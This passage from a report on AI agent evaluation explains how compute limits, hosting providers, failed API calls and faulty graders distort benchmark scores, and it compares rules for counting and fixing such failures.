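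No filter can remove answers that a model learned in training. Pang and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 answered up to 28 percent of BrowseComp questions without access to the web or local files. Private questions avoid most of these problems, since there should be no answer key online to find or memorise. Search providers' scores still differed widely on the private questions in Artificial Analysis's index, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain all the differences between them.

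## Varying compute limits and the model's own API provider

An agent that never searches the web still depends on the machine that runs its commands and the company that hosts its model. In tests that kept the model fixed, removing memory and processor limits raised one agent's score by 6 points, and one open model's scores differed by more than 40 points between hosting companies.

### Six resource settings on Terminal-Bench

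In a February 2026 post, Anthropic reports that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the public leaderboard. Up to 6 percent of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability to solve the task.

The cause was how Anthropic's cluster enforced the benchmark's resource limits. Container software reserves a guaranteed allocation for each container from the start, and shuts the container down if it exceeds a separate kill limit. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends one amount of memory and processor power for each task, and Anthropic's cluster used that amount as both the allocation and the limit. A container with 4 GB of memory would therefore be shut down if it briefly needed slightly more. The leaderboard ran on another company's containers, which could briefly exceed their allocation, so agents on the two systems were effectively taking different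 tests under the same specification.

To measure the effect, Anthropic ran the benchmark under six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts (1x) to no cap at all. The Claude model, the harness and the tasks stayed the same. The post gives error rates for three of the settings:

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Change in score from 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x, strict | 5.8% | |
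| 3x | 2.1% | About +2 points, within the noise |
| Uncapped | 0.5% | +6 points (p below 0.01) |

When the limit rose from 1x to 3x, errors fell by almost two thirds, but the score didn't clearly change (p = 0.40). Most of the tasks that crashed under the strict limit would have failed anyway, because the agent wasn't on its way to a correct solution when its container crashed.

Above 3x, the extra resources did more than prevent crashes. Errors fell by another 1.6 points, while the score rose by almost 4. Even if the model had solved every task that no longer hit an error, that would explain less than half of the rise. Anthropic attributes the rest to approaches that only work with plenty of resources, such as installing large packages or running memory-intensive test suites.

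A memory limit can favour one strategy over another. The task bn-fit-modify, for example, requires the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Some models begin by installing the standard Python packages for data science, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. A tester with small containers would conclude that the second group is better at this task, but the difference might disappear in larger containers.

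The effect of compute limits on scores depends on the model, but nobody has measured by how much. Anthropic repeated the experiment on several of its own models and found that the effect was in the same direction each time but varied in size. It didn't publish the scores for each model, and it hasn't rigorously tested models from other companies.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose programming tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic varied the memory on 227 problems, with 10 attempts at each, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. The post doesn't include a significance test. With 2,270 attempts per setting, the standard error of the difference on these problems is at most about 1.5 points, and probably under 1, since most problems tend to have the same result on every attempt. The score also rose with each increase in memory, which makes chance a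 less likely explanation.

### When to doubt a small lead

Anthropic advises readers to doubt leaderboard leads below 3 points until the testers have documented and matched their configurations. Moderate changes in resources moved its Terminal-Bench score by just under 2 points, and sampling error adds another 1 or 2.

The threshold is a rule of thumb based mainly on one benchmark. A 5-point lead could still come from compute if one tester enforced strict limits and the other had none. On SWE-bench, the same rule may be too cautious. Still, it would cover many published comparisons. In a mid-2026 snapshot of Terminal-Bench's version 2.1 leaderboard, the top six entries scored 83.8, 83.1, 80.4, 79.3, 78.9 and 78.4 percent, so each was less than 3 points from the next. According to the wiki article *Terminal Bench* on systems-analysis.ru, entrants to that leaderboard may not change the time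 limits or resources. That rules out the largest differences, but two clusters can still enforce the same limits differently, as Anthropic's experience shows.

For its own tests, Anthropic recommends guaranteeing the specified resources and raising the kill limit to a level where the score stays within noise of the score under the strict setting. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, that limit was three times the specification. The web page *Terminal-Bench 2.0* reports that Anthropic later tested Claude Mythos Preview with the same settings.

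Averaging several runs is a weaker remedy. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers two coding models, lists memory and processor allocation as one reason other developers' scores are hard to reproduce, and it averages four runs to deal with infrastructure noise. Averaging smooths out occasional crashes, but it doesn't remove the effect of a kill limit set too low.

### Larger budgets and more time

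Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since revised its limits twice. Terminal-Bench (2026) found that eight of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 had budgets too small for at least one valid solution to finish consistently. Version 2.1, from May 2026, corrected these and 20 other faulty tasks. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most, about 12 points. But the release also repaired outdated software dependencies and misleading instructions, so this gain doesn't show how much the larger budgets contributed.

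The order of the agents barely changed between versions 2.0 and 2.1. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports a rank correlation of 0.958 across 19 agents, where 1 would mean an identical order. But if an old agent's score on version 2.0 is compared with a new agent's score on version 2.1, the new agent could gain up to 12 points from the fixes alone.

Time limits can have a larger effect than memory limits. When Buchanan and colleagues switched an OpenAI model from the Codex harness to Terminus-2, accuracy fell by up to 29.9 points. The gap closed when they raised the time limit for each task, and they concluded that Terminus-2 had been running out of time. A team that tested only the shorter limit could have mistaken a difference in speed for a difference in ability.

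Version 4.0, from August 2026, follows Anthropic's method. The maintainers ran the tasks with far more resources than needed, then chose limits that didn't affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. Snorkel AI, which helped support the release, explains that agents had failed some tasks only because the budget was too small.

Even then, Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes exceeded the time limit or the maximum reply length. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, against 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. Terminal-Bench notes that its testers hadn't switched on a setting that allows longer replies, which might have helped.

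A slow model API also uses up an agent's time. Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day. They suspect that the API responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but they haven't measured the effect. Tests of different hosting companies give much stronger evidence that the API affects scores.

### One open model, fifteen providers

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, any company can host it. In December 2025, Epoch AI tested several such models through different providers on the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond. It ran the questions four times with each provider and averaged the scores. The test involves no web search or other tools, so the differences in a model's scores between providers come from how they serve it.

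The largest reported gap between providers was for GLM-4.6. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gives scores for 15 providers, read from Epoch AI's chart. The model scored about 80 percent through Together, and through Fireworks when Epoch AI used Fireworks' API directly, but below 40 percent through Mancer and AtlasCloud. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's gpt-oss, scores ranged only from 74 to 80 percent, which could be due to chance.

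Epoch AI traced the low scores to several faults. Some arose on the way through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers through a single interface:

| Fault | Providers affected |
|---|---|
| Rate-limit errors | Fireworks (through OpenRouter), GMICloud, Mancer, Parasail, DeepInfra, SiliconFlow |
| Empty replies, or replies that stop early | AtlasCloud, Mancer, Fireworks (through OpenRouter) |
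| Lower token limit than advertised | SiliconFlow, Friendly, Cerebras |
| Reasoning setting lost on the way | Amazon Bedrock (through OpenRouter, gpt-oss only) |

Part of the gap arose because Epoch AI marked calls that still failed after three retries as wrong answers. A provider that rejected many calls therefore scored badly even if its copy of the model was sound. Epoch AI's stricter rule for its public hub, to clear the errors first, would have removed much of that penalty. That rule might not catch a reply that stops halfway, because a provider can return one without an error message.

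On Amazon Bedrock, gpt-oss-120B performed the same at all three reasoning levels because the reasoning setting didn't arrive correctly from OpenRouter. A team using that route would have concluded that extra reasoning doesn't help, although it clearly helped the same model on BrowseComp-Plus.

Epoch AI found that providers served GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. New releases often have bugs that providers fix over time. A team that compares a new model with an old one in the first weeks after release may therefore underrate the new one, even if the same provider hosts both.

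The spread would probably have been wider if Epoch AI hadn't dropped providers whose token limits were too low for a given model. For example, gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 tokens to answer GPQA-Diamond properly, and some providers didn't allow that many.

Epoch AI also compared providers of GLM-4.6 on the retail part of tau-bench, an agent benchmark in which a second language model plays the customer. Each provider served both the agent and the customer, so a fault could lower the score by affecting either one. The format of the API requests can also affect scores. MiniMax, which develops its own models, reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench between its API and the standard format that most providers offer.

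### Comparing hosts with a reference copy

Comparing providers with one another can't show how well the model would do if nothing went wrong. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) therefore hosted the official weights itself, with the developers' recommended settings, and compared each provider's endpoint (its version of the model) with that copy. It ran three tests several times each, covering tool calling, hard science questions and recall from long documents.

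The gap between providers varied by model. For GLM-5.2, the endpoints with the tightest output limits scored half the reference or less on the science questions, because they cut the model off before it had finished reasoning. For gpt-oss-120B, some endpoints scored 22 percent on tool calling, against 37 percent for the reference. This difference matters most for agents, since a provider that garbles tool calls can break every step of a task. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, most endpoints were statistically indistinguishable from the reference.

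*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) found a smaller spread among 19 endpoints for gpt-oss-120B, with combined quality scores from 73.8 to 78.6. On AIME 2025, a mathematics contest with 30 questions, accuracy ranged from 41.5 to 51.0 percent in the paper's table. That gap is 9.5 points, or about three questions, although the abstract gives 12.5 points.

Gao and colleagues blame quantization, storing a model's weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run. The six endpoints that used an 8-bit format averaged 9 points lower on AIME than the 13 they classed as full precision. But Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* lists a 4-bit format as native for much of gpt-oss-120B. An 8-bit version therefore needn't lose much, and other differences between the endpoints may explain part of the gap.

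A provider can also differ from a reference without being worse. *DiFR* (2025) compared the output of five public Llama 3.1 8B services with a reference copy and found substantial differences, which could come from heavy quantization or from harmless choices such as how a provider formats the prompt. The tester can also be at fault. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, when users reported odd benchmark scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, its developer traced many of them to incorrect sampling settings. The developer then fixed those settings in its own API, but its tests of other hosts still found widespread differences from the official service.

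Endpoints also change over time. *KBF* (2026) retested eleven of them after nine weeks. One, which served a Qwen3.5 model, disagreed with its own earlier answers 7.8 percent of the time, up from 1.7 percent. Among eleven tests, one result that extreme (p = 0.023) could easily occur by chance, but *KBF* found the same shift on the official API.

Some infrastructure faults lower scores without raising the error count. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *Failure Atlas*, describe a bug in a gateway, the software that passes requests to model providers. When two processes handled the same conversation at once, one overwrote the other's turn, so the model answered without part of the history. Every request still returned a success code. The engineers noticed the bug only because their benchmark scores fell when many sessions ran at the same time.

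### Noise to remove, or part of the product?

Anthropic thinks public benchmarks should usually measure the model alone, and that every test would ideally run on identical hardware, including the hardware that serves the model. OpenRouter's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard reflects a similar view. It averages only successful runs, and OpenRouter treats a large gap in scores between providers of the same model as a sign of a misconfigured or degraded endpoint.

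The opposing view is that nobody uses a model without a machine and a provider. Gao and colleagues argue that the endpoint is the right thing to measure because that is what customers choose. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) similarly treat a hosted model as a service that varies by provider and over time. Li, He and colleagues work for a company that routes requests between providers, so they have a commercial interest in this view. Their data cover price, speed and compatibility, not answer quality.

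Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on quality in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. They sent the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chat website, within seconds of each other. Accuracy was 3.4 points higher through the API on average. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 through the API. The companies don't reveal which version answers on the website, so some of the gap may come from a different model. Many of the questions came from a reduced set chosen to be especially informative, so the gap on the full benchmarks could be smaller. Still, API scores seem to slightly overstate how well the chat products perform.

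Neither view settles which failures should count. A token limit that cuts off long replies affects every customer who asks a hard question, but a rate limit may affect only a tester who sends hundreds of questions at once. Counting rate-limit failures can therefore make the service look worse than it is for an ordinary user. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up programs, excludes runs that an API failure interrupted but scores those in which the agent ran out of memory. Scoring memory failures is sensible when efficiency is part of the task, but it would be more debatable on bn-fit-modify, where installing the standard packages is a mistake only if the container is small.

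The right choice depends on who will use the score. A company that plans to host the weights itself needs something like Artificial Analysis's reference result. A company that buys access from a particular provider needs that provider's score, including any failures its users would encounter. If it tests one model through Together and another through AtlasCloud, it can learn which service to buy, but not which model is better.

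## Rate limits, failed calls and faulty graders found in run logs

A team has to know that a failure happened before it can decide how to count it. The final score won't show the failure, but the run logs, which record each call and its reply, often will. Several researchers have rechecked their logs and found that what they had taken for an agent's behaviour was really a broken service or a faulty grader. Their case reports show that these faults happen but not how often, because researchers who never checked their logs, or who checked and found nothing, are unlikely to write about it.

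### A fetch error that hid one gap and created another

The most detailed case comes from *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), which compared three harnesses by running five models on the 139 validation questions in GAIA's first two levels, with three attempts at each question. In ReAct, the model alternates between planning and acting in a single loop. Planner-Actor-Rater gives planning, tool use and checking to separate roles. Planner-then-executor writes a plan without using tools and then carries it out.

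Partway through the study, attempts with Anthropic's Claude models began to fail. Anthropic's page-fetching tool had started returning a new error code when a model requested a URL that no longer appeared in the conversation, which could happen in a long run after the harness had cut older tool calls to save space. Anthropic's Python SDK couldn't read the code. The unreadable reply went back to the API with the next request, and the API rejected it, which ended the attempt. Starace patched the SDK to read the code, but attempts still ended when the error reached the harness.

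The fault ruined 314 of the 6,255 planned attempts. All 314 used Claude models with one of the two planning harnesses, and the fault hit one in eight attempts with those combinations. ReAct was unaffected because it had a different browsing tool.

Starace analysed the results in three ways, or "slices". The primary slice includes every attempt and marks the broken ones wrong. The robust slice removes the 314 attempts. The intersection slice keeps a question only if every combination of model and harness completed at least one attempt at it. The table shows the gap in points between each Claude model's best and worst harness:

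| Model and level | Primary | Robust | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, Level 1 | 23.3 | 25.0 | 23.7 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Level 1 | 6.9 | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| Opus 4.7, Level 1 | 12.6 | 2.9 | 11.5 |
| Haiku 4.5, Level 2 | 20.2 | 26.2 | 22.1 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Level 2 | 9.7 | 22.1 | 10.8 |
| Opus 4.7, Level 2 | 14.0 | 27.9 | 13.7 |

Excluding broken attempts, rather than marking them wrong, nearly eliminated the gap between Opus's scores with different harnesses at Level 1 and doubled it at Level 2. On the easier Level 1 questions, Opus scored 83.0 percent with ReAct and 70.4 percent with planner-then-executor, which had 25 broken attempts marked wrong. Excluding those attempts raised the planner-then-executor score to 83.6 percent. On the harder Level 2 questions, Opus scored 55.8 percent with ReAct and 69.8 percent with Planner-Actor-Rater, which had 43 broken attempts marked wrong. Excluding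 those raised the Planner-Actor-Rater score to 83.7 percent.

(The 3-point gap that remains at Level 1 means little. The best of three harnesses will nearly always beat the worst by a few points, even if all three are equally good.)

### Why the intersection slice barely moved

The intersection slice still counts most broken attempts as wrong, so its agreement with the primary slice rather than the robust one is not an independent check. It requires only one completed attempt per combination, so it keeps 52 of the 53 questions at Level 1 and 80 of the 86 at Level 2, including the broken attempts at those questions. Starace's cost tables confirm that these attempts are kept, since they list 240 attempts for every combination at Level 2, or three for each of the 80 questions.

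Dropping six questions gives every combination in the slice the same questions, but the fault mostly removed individual attempts rather than whole questions. Dropping them eliminates at most 18 of Opus's 43 broken attempts with Planner-Actor-Rater, leaving at least 25. The slice's agreement with the primary slice is therefore no reason to trust the uncorrected gaps.

The robust slice also has a weakness, because it gives the right answer only if the broken attempts would have succeeded as often as the others. Those attempts may well have been harder, since the error tended to follow long runs. Starace suggests that the broken attempts wouldn't have raised the scores, because accuracy on completed attempts is usually at least as high as overall accuracy. But when errors count as wrong, accuracy on completed attempts can never be lower than overall accuracy, so this comparison isn't evidence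 either way.

A safer approach is to calculate the worst and best cases. Planner-Actor-Rater would lead ReAct by 14 points at Level 2 if all 43 of Opus's broken attempts with it had failed, and by 31 if all had succeeded. It therefore leads on any assumption about those attempts, though the size of the lead is uncertain. At Level 1, the same calculation puts planner-then-executor anywhere from 13 points behind ReAct to 3 points ahead, so a real gap is still possible.

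A better solution is to compare the harnesses on first attempts alone, since only 5 of the 314 broken attempts were first attempts and 242 were third attempts. This would avoid nearly all of the problem without removing the harder questions, but it would discard two thirds of the data.

### A confound that no slice removes

Even the corrected 28-point gap reflects differences in tools as well as harness structure. ReAct agents had a web browser, while agents in the other two harnesses had a search tool and a text editor. Starace acknowledges that any comparison with ReAct therefore changes both. Planner-Actor-Rater and planner-then-executor had the same tools, and Opus's Level 2 scores with them differed by only 1.3 points. But Haiku scored 26 points higher at Level 2 with Planner-Actor-Rater, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 11 points higher with planner-then-executor.

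The search tool also used each model provider's own search service where one was available, so a Claude model and a Gemini model could get different results for the same query. This confound matters for one of the study's main conclusions. At Level 2, Planner-Actor-Rater clearly beat ReAct in the robust slice for all three Claude models but not for Gemini or GPT-5.5, and Starace concludes that the advantage depends on the model family. But models from the same family also shared a provider's search service, so the advantage could come from replacing the browser with Anthropic's search and fetch tools rather than from anything the Claude models have in common. Running all five models with one outside search API would separate the two explanations.

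### Failed calls recorded as decisions

Starace's logs at least marked the broken attempts as errors, but in two other cases the harness recorded failed calls as the agent's choices.

*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) tests agents in a simulated supply chain. Four agents each run one company and order stock from the next company in the chain for 12 rounds. Amar measures how much more the companies' orders fluctuate than customer demand does, and how often an agent tries to break a rule, for example by ordering more than it can pay for.

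In the first round of tests, Amar ran three models in parallel. GPT-6 Luna exceeded an account limit of 20 requests a minute, and 8 of its 288 calls failed even after retries. The simulation treated each failed call as an order for zero units and logged it as a rule violation. In a second round that respected the limit, Luna broke a rule once in 288 decisions, so the eight false violations would have greatly overstated how often it broke rules. The false zeros also made its orders look more erratic.

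Half of the games included a fire at the supplier's plant. All eight of Luna's failed calls were in the games without a fire, so they affected only one arm of the comparison meant to show how Luna responds to a disruption.

Failed calls did not explain all the variation between rounds. An early draft blamed them for Luna's first-round results, but Amar then compared the two rounds of fire games, which used the same customer demand and had no failed calls. In one pair of games, the supplier's fluctuation measure was 8 in the first round and 134 in the second, because small differences in early orders had grown as they passed along the chain. Many errors in a log are therefore a reason to rerun a test, but they don't prove that the errors caused the result.

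The harness in Erdem's (2026) security study, *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, used a more misleading label. It retried calls that hit a rate limit but recorded other errors from Anthropic's API as refusals by the model. During a period of heavy demand, 91 of 1,135 calls to Claude Sonnet 4 returned a server overload error, and the harness logged all 91 as refusals. It also ended a run whenever it recorded a refusal after the first two steps, so the overload cut short 39 of the 100 runs.

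An earlier draft reported that Claude had refused in 42 percent of runs. When Erdem read every log entry, all 91 supposed refusals contained the same overload message, and none contained a refusal written by the model. The failed calls also came back after half a second on average, while real replies in the same batch took at least two seconds. Readers could have drawn conclusions about Claude's safety training from a shortage of server capacity.

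### A grader that changed what it was grading

Faulty measuring software can distort scores even when every call succeeds. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026; not the Chen of BrowseComp-Plus) audits the grader of tau-bench, the benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. The agent looks up and changes records in a company's database. To pass, it must leave the database in the right state and include any required information in its replies.

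The grader takes a fingerprint of the database as the agent left it, then resets the database, carries out the reference solution and takes a second fingerprint. If the two match, the agent passes the database check. The grader never restores the agent's version of the database. This doesn't affect the first score, but Chen's harness graded each session again after it had ended. By then the database held the reference solution, so the grader was comparing the reference solution with itself, and an agent that said goodbye without changing anything could pass the check.

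Chen corrected the labels by replaying each agent's recorded tool calls on a clean database. All 33,402 tool replies matched the originals exactly, which is good evidence that the replay was faithful. The correction changed 1,244 of the 4,320 sessions from a pass to a fail and none from a fail to a pass, lowering the success rate from 94.3 to 65.5 percent.

| Agent | Recorded success (%) | Corrected success (%) | Fall (points) |
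|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0 | 64.4 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7 | 73.1 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9 | 71.9 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6 | 52.5 | 33.1 |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from first place to third after the correction. Its recorded lead over Qwen3.7-Plus had been only 0.3 points, too small to establish a winner. Qwen3.7-Plus now leads it by 8.8 points, with a 95 percent interval of 2.0 to 15.6, though the top two remain too close to rank. The fault could only turn failures into passes, so the agents that most often left the database in the wrong state gained the most.

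Even 65.5 percent may be too high, because the grader accepts a required number if its digits appear inside a longer number, and Chen's correction doesn't change that. The reset doesn't affect scores from tau-bench's own harness, which reads the result once and doesn't access the database again.

Other users had already reported the side effect, along with a related one that corrupts the logs. The grader adds the reference solution's actions to the environment's record of what the agent did, so tool-call counts taken from that record can include calls the agent never made. One user found these extra actions in 1,523 of 2,334 records in a public archive of runs on tau-bench's airline tasks. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls, but a full set of correct ones was listed.

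Grading the same session twice to see whether the verdict changes can miss a faulty grader, because the grader can give the same wrong verdict both times. Chen planted faults in three graders, and this check caught none of the 57 faults that altered the graders' behaviour. A fuller set of checks caught 54 of them. Among other things, it tested whether grading left the database unchanged and whether the grader failed an agent that did nothing. Chen designed both the faults and the checks, so the checks may catch a smaller share of the faults that occur in practice.

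### Which failures count as infrastructure errors

Someone still has to classify each failure found in a log, which is sometimes easy. For example, Starace's Anthropic account ran out of credit twice, and the API rejected 1,446 attempts before they reached a model. Starace set those logs aside and reran the attempts. If a script had automatically marked them wrong, they would have equalled almost a quarter of the number of attempts planned for the study.

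Other failures are partly caused by the agent. In the same study, 13 attempts ended because the conversation exceeded the model's context window, which depends on both the harness and how the model uses it. Another 15 ended because Anthropic's content filter blocked the output, 13 of them on a question about the lyrics of a Michael Jackson song. A customer who asked that question could be blocked too. Starace counts both kinds of failure as wrong answers, even in the robust slice.

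In a similar case from the supply-chain tests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed to answer on 22 of 288 calls because Amar had limited replies to 4,000 tokens. With a limit of 12,000, seven calls still failed because the model used all its tokens on hidden reasoning before writing an answer. These failures depended on both the limit and how the model used its tokens. Amar now reports failed calls and their causes separately from the agents' decisions, so readers can decide which failures to attribute to the model.

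### Four ways to count them

The simplest rule is to mark every failed run wrong, as in Starace's primary slice and Epoch AI's comparison of hosting companies. This prevents the tester from excusing inconvenient results, but it lowers the score and can distort a comparison, as it did for Opus.

A second rule is to drop the failed runs, as Buchanan and colleagues did when they analysed why agents fail on Terminal-Bench. They kept only trials that ended in a pass, a wrong answer or an agent timeout. This excluded about 27 percent of the trials, which had ended in login errors, interruptions by a provider, crashed containers and similar failures. They give this figure for the failure analysis, not for their leaderboard scores.

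Dropping runs does not bias the score if they are a random sample, but with 27 percent missing, the score could be far off if they are not. If an agent passes 60 percent of the remaining trials, its true pass rate could be anywhere from 44 to 71 percent, depending on how the missing trials would have gone. If the missing trials were mostly on harder tasks, the score is too high. The bias can also favour one arm of a comparison. An agent that makes more calls loses more of its hard tasks, so it can appear to improve just because its remaining tasks are easier.

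The filter may also miss some infrastructure failures. More than half of the failed trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ended in a timeout, which Buchanan and colleagues count as the agent's own result. But a slow API can also cause a timeout, and the label alone doesn't show whether the agent or the API caused it.

A third rule is to retry until the call succeeds. Artificial Analysis does this in its Search Index when a search provider returns an error or takes too long, so no published result contains a failed search. This works well for comparing the quality of search results. But a provider that rejects one call in ten can score as well as one that never fails, so a buyer also needs to see the failure rate.

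*SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned test of how much packaged instructions help agents. If an API timeout, a network fault or a refused software licence interrupts a run, the team will repeat or flag the run and never count it against the model. If the problem keeps recurring for one combination of task, model and settings, they will report that combination as not comparable. That is better than publishing a misleading number, but it could leave gaps in the results for the combinations that put the most strain on a service. The team has not yet published results, so these rules are untested.

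Repeating whole runs can also bias scores, even if every task eventually gets one. Suppose an agent attempts a task by a short route of 10 calls half the time and by a long route of 50 calls the other half. It succeeds on 80 percent of short runs and 40 percent of long ones, so its true success rate is 60 percent. If each call has a 1 percent chance of failing and any failure restarts the run, 90 percent of short runs finish without a restart, compared with 61 percent of long ones. Short runs then make up 60 percent of completed runs, and the measured success rate rises to 64 percent. Retrying only the failed call avoids this bias if the rest of the run is still intact.

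The fourth rule is to report the failure to the agent as a failed tool call and let it continue. Artificial Analysis does this when a web page returns an error or takes more than 15 seconds to download. This rule is the closest to ordinary use, where agents encounter dead links, and it gives an advantage to agents that recover well. It also makes the score depend on which pages fail or load slowly that day, which can bias a comparison if the arms run at different times.

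Artificial Analysis applies the same rule when a model requests a page that the search tool did not return. A similar mistake caused Starace's 314 broken attempts, in which Claude requested pages whose addresses had disappeared from the conversation. In the Search Index, such a request counts as one failed call, and the agent can still find the answer elsewhere.

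## Rerunning a comparison with the backend fixed

Once a team has decided how to count failed calls, it can rerun a comparison that mixed two backends. In the earlier invented example, the old prompt scored 50 percent with the old search API, and the new prompt scored 47 percent with its replacement. The team has tested two of the four combinations of prompt and API and wants to know whether the new prompt helped.

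### Which run to do first

The team should first run the old prompt on the new API. Subtracting that score from the new prompt's score gives the prompt's effect on the provider the team will use from now on. In the invented case, the old prompt scores 43 percent there, so the new prompt adds 4 points. The same run also shows that switching providers lowered the old prompt's score by 7 points.

| New run | What it shows, together with the existing scores | If the old API has closed |
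|---|---|---|
| Old prompt, new API | The prompt's effect on the new API, and the switch's effect on the old prompt | Still possible |
| New prompt, old API | The prompt's effect on the old API, and the switch's effect on the new prompt | Impossible, except partly from stored replies |
| Both | All of the above, and whether the prompt's effect depends on the API | Impossible |

These subtractions assume that neither provider has changed since the original runs. If the new prompt's score is four months old, running only the old prompt today compares the two prompts on different versions of the same provider. Rerunning both prompts on the new API at the same time is safer, and the new prompt's original 47 percent can serve as a check. If it now scores 55 percent, something other than the prompt has probably changed.

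If the old API has closed, the team can't test whether the prompt would have helped there. It can still test whether the prompt helps on the new API, which is enough for most decisions. If the intervention was a new model and the old model is no longer available either, nobody can repair the original comparison, and the team needs a new baseline.

Old logs can help a little. *LongSearchEval* (2026), a benchmark of long web searches, distinguishes between recalculating scores from stored records, rerunning the graders, and rechecking the cited pages. Recalculating always gives the same result, but rerunning the graders relies on outside models that may have changed, and rechecking the citations relies on pages that may have moved or disappeared. Regrading both arms' old transcripts with one grader requires no new agent runs and removes any difference in grading. It can't show what the new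 prompt would have done with the old provider's results, because the agent would have made different searches.

### Four degrees of fixing

"The same backend" can mean several things, from a shared live provider to a search engine that a model simulates.

| Method | What it holds constant | What can still differ | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One live provider, both arms in one short window | Provider, settings and approximate date | Changes within the window | Nobody can repeat the test exactly |
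| Stored replies | The reply to any query already in the store | Replies to new queries | Building the store, and handling misses |
| Frozen corpus | Documents and retriever | The agent's own choices | Hosting, and documents that age |
| Simulated results | The facts an agent can find | The wording of the results | A model call per search, and less realism |

### One live provider in one short window

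Using the same search provider for every run doesn't keep the backend fixed, because the provider's results can change. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, introduced DiscoBench, 211 questions that test whether an agent asks the user about an ambiguity or guesses. Every agent searched through Tavily. The team warns in an appendix that the same query can return different snippets, rankings and even websites on different days, because the web changes and Tavily can update its index or ranking without notice. They therefore describe a DiscoBench score as "an expectation over Tavily snapshots", meaning an average over the versions of Tavily that an agent might encounter.

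Tao and colleagues recommend running all the agents in a comparison within one short, unbroken period, and storing and publishing Tavily's raw replies where possible. They also argue that changes at Tavily should affect only the agent's path and the number of searches, not whether the questions can be answered, because the answers are stable facts that appear in many well-indexed sources. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and an agent on a longer path can still run out of steps before it finds the answer.

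Rate limits can make a short window hard to arrange. Tao and colleagues could send only five simultaneous requests to GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, but up to 300 to the other models. If every question took ten minutes and used one request at a time, a model with the higher limit would finish all 211 in ten minutes, while a model with the lower limit would need about seven hours. Tao and colleagues say that this affected the running time but not the correctness of the answers. Even so, some agents would have used Tavily over a much longer period than others.

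Interleaving the arms avoids this problem. For each question, the harness picks at random which arm goes first, runs it, and starts the other as soon as possible. Both arms therefore move through the questions at the speed of the slower one. If the provider changes its ranking halfway through, the change affects roughly the same questions in each arm. Each arm also needs enough quota of its own, so that one agent's searches can't make the other's fail.

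This method takes little work beyond the runs themselves, but the result applies only to the week in which they were done. Repeating the comparison on another date shows how much the timing matters. In *Beyond Classification Accuracy*, Karasawa, Takeshige and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of finding fake shopping sites through Google's search API. They ran the new method three times and the old one twice, changing only the start time. The new method reached 6.7 to 8.3 times as many websites as the old one, depending on which two runs they compared. Changes in search results could easily hide a 3-point gain on a benchmark, though not an effect as large as this one.

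### Stored replies

A harness can also save every reply and return it whenever an agent repeats the request. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific safety risks, does this for the web searches its graders make. It stores the full list of links and snippets from each search under the query, search settings and date limit, and contacts the live service only if the store has no match. In *GroupTravelBench* (2026), which tests travel planning for groups, the tools contact live services only while the developers are filling the store, never during an evaluation.

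The idea goes back at least to *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), which tried to reproduce results from ToolBench, a benchmark built on thousands of public APIs. Only 44.4 percent of the API calls it tried still worked. All four methods it retested scored lower than originally reported, although ToolBench's unreliable grader may explain some of the decline. *StableToolBench* replaced the APIs with a server that looks for a stored reply, then tries the real API, and finally uses GPT-4 Turbo to imitate it, saving whatever it returns. With this server in place, disabling half of the working tools hardly changed the scores.

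Guo and colleagues also measured how often the store had an answer, and their figures reveal a weakness:

| Agent | Chain-of-thought method (% of calls found in store) | Tree-search method (% of calls found in store) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 0613 (already in store) | 96.7 | 97.0 |
| GPT-4 0613 (already in store) | 96.5 | 97.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 1106 (newer) | 91.4 | 75.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (newer) | 88.2 | 77.8 |

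The store covered nearly every call from agents whose earlier runs had helped fill it. For the newer models, up to a quarter of calls had to go to a live API or the simulator. Comparing an old agent with a new one would therefore have meant using two partly different backends. The same problem can arise with a single model, as the store had replies for 88 percent of GPT-4 Turbo's calls with one method and 78 percent with the other.

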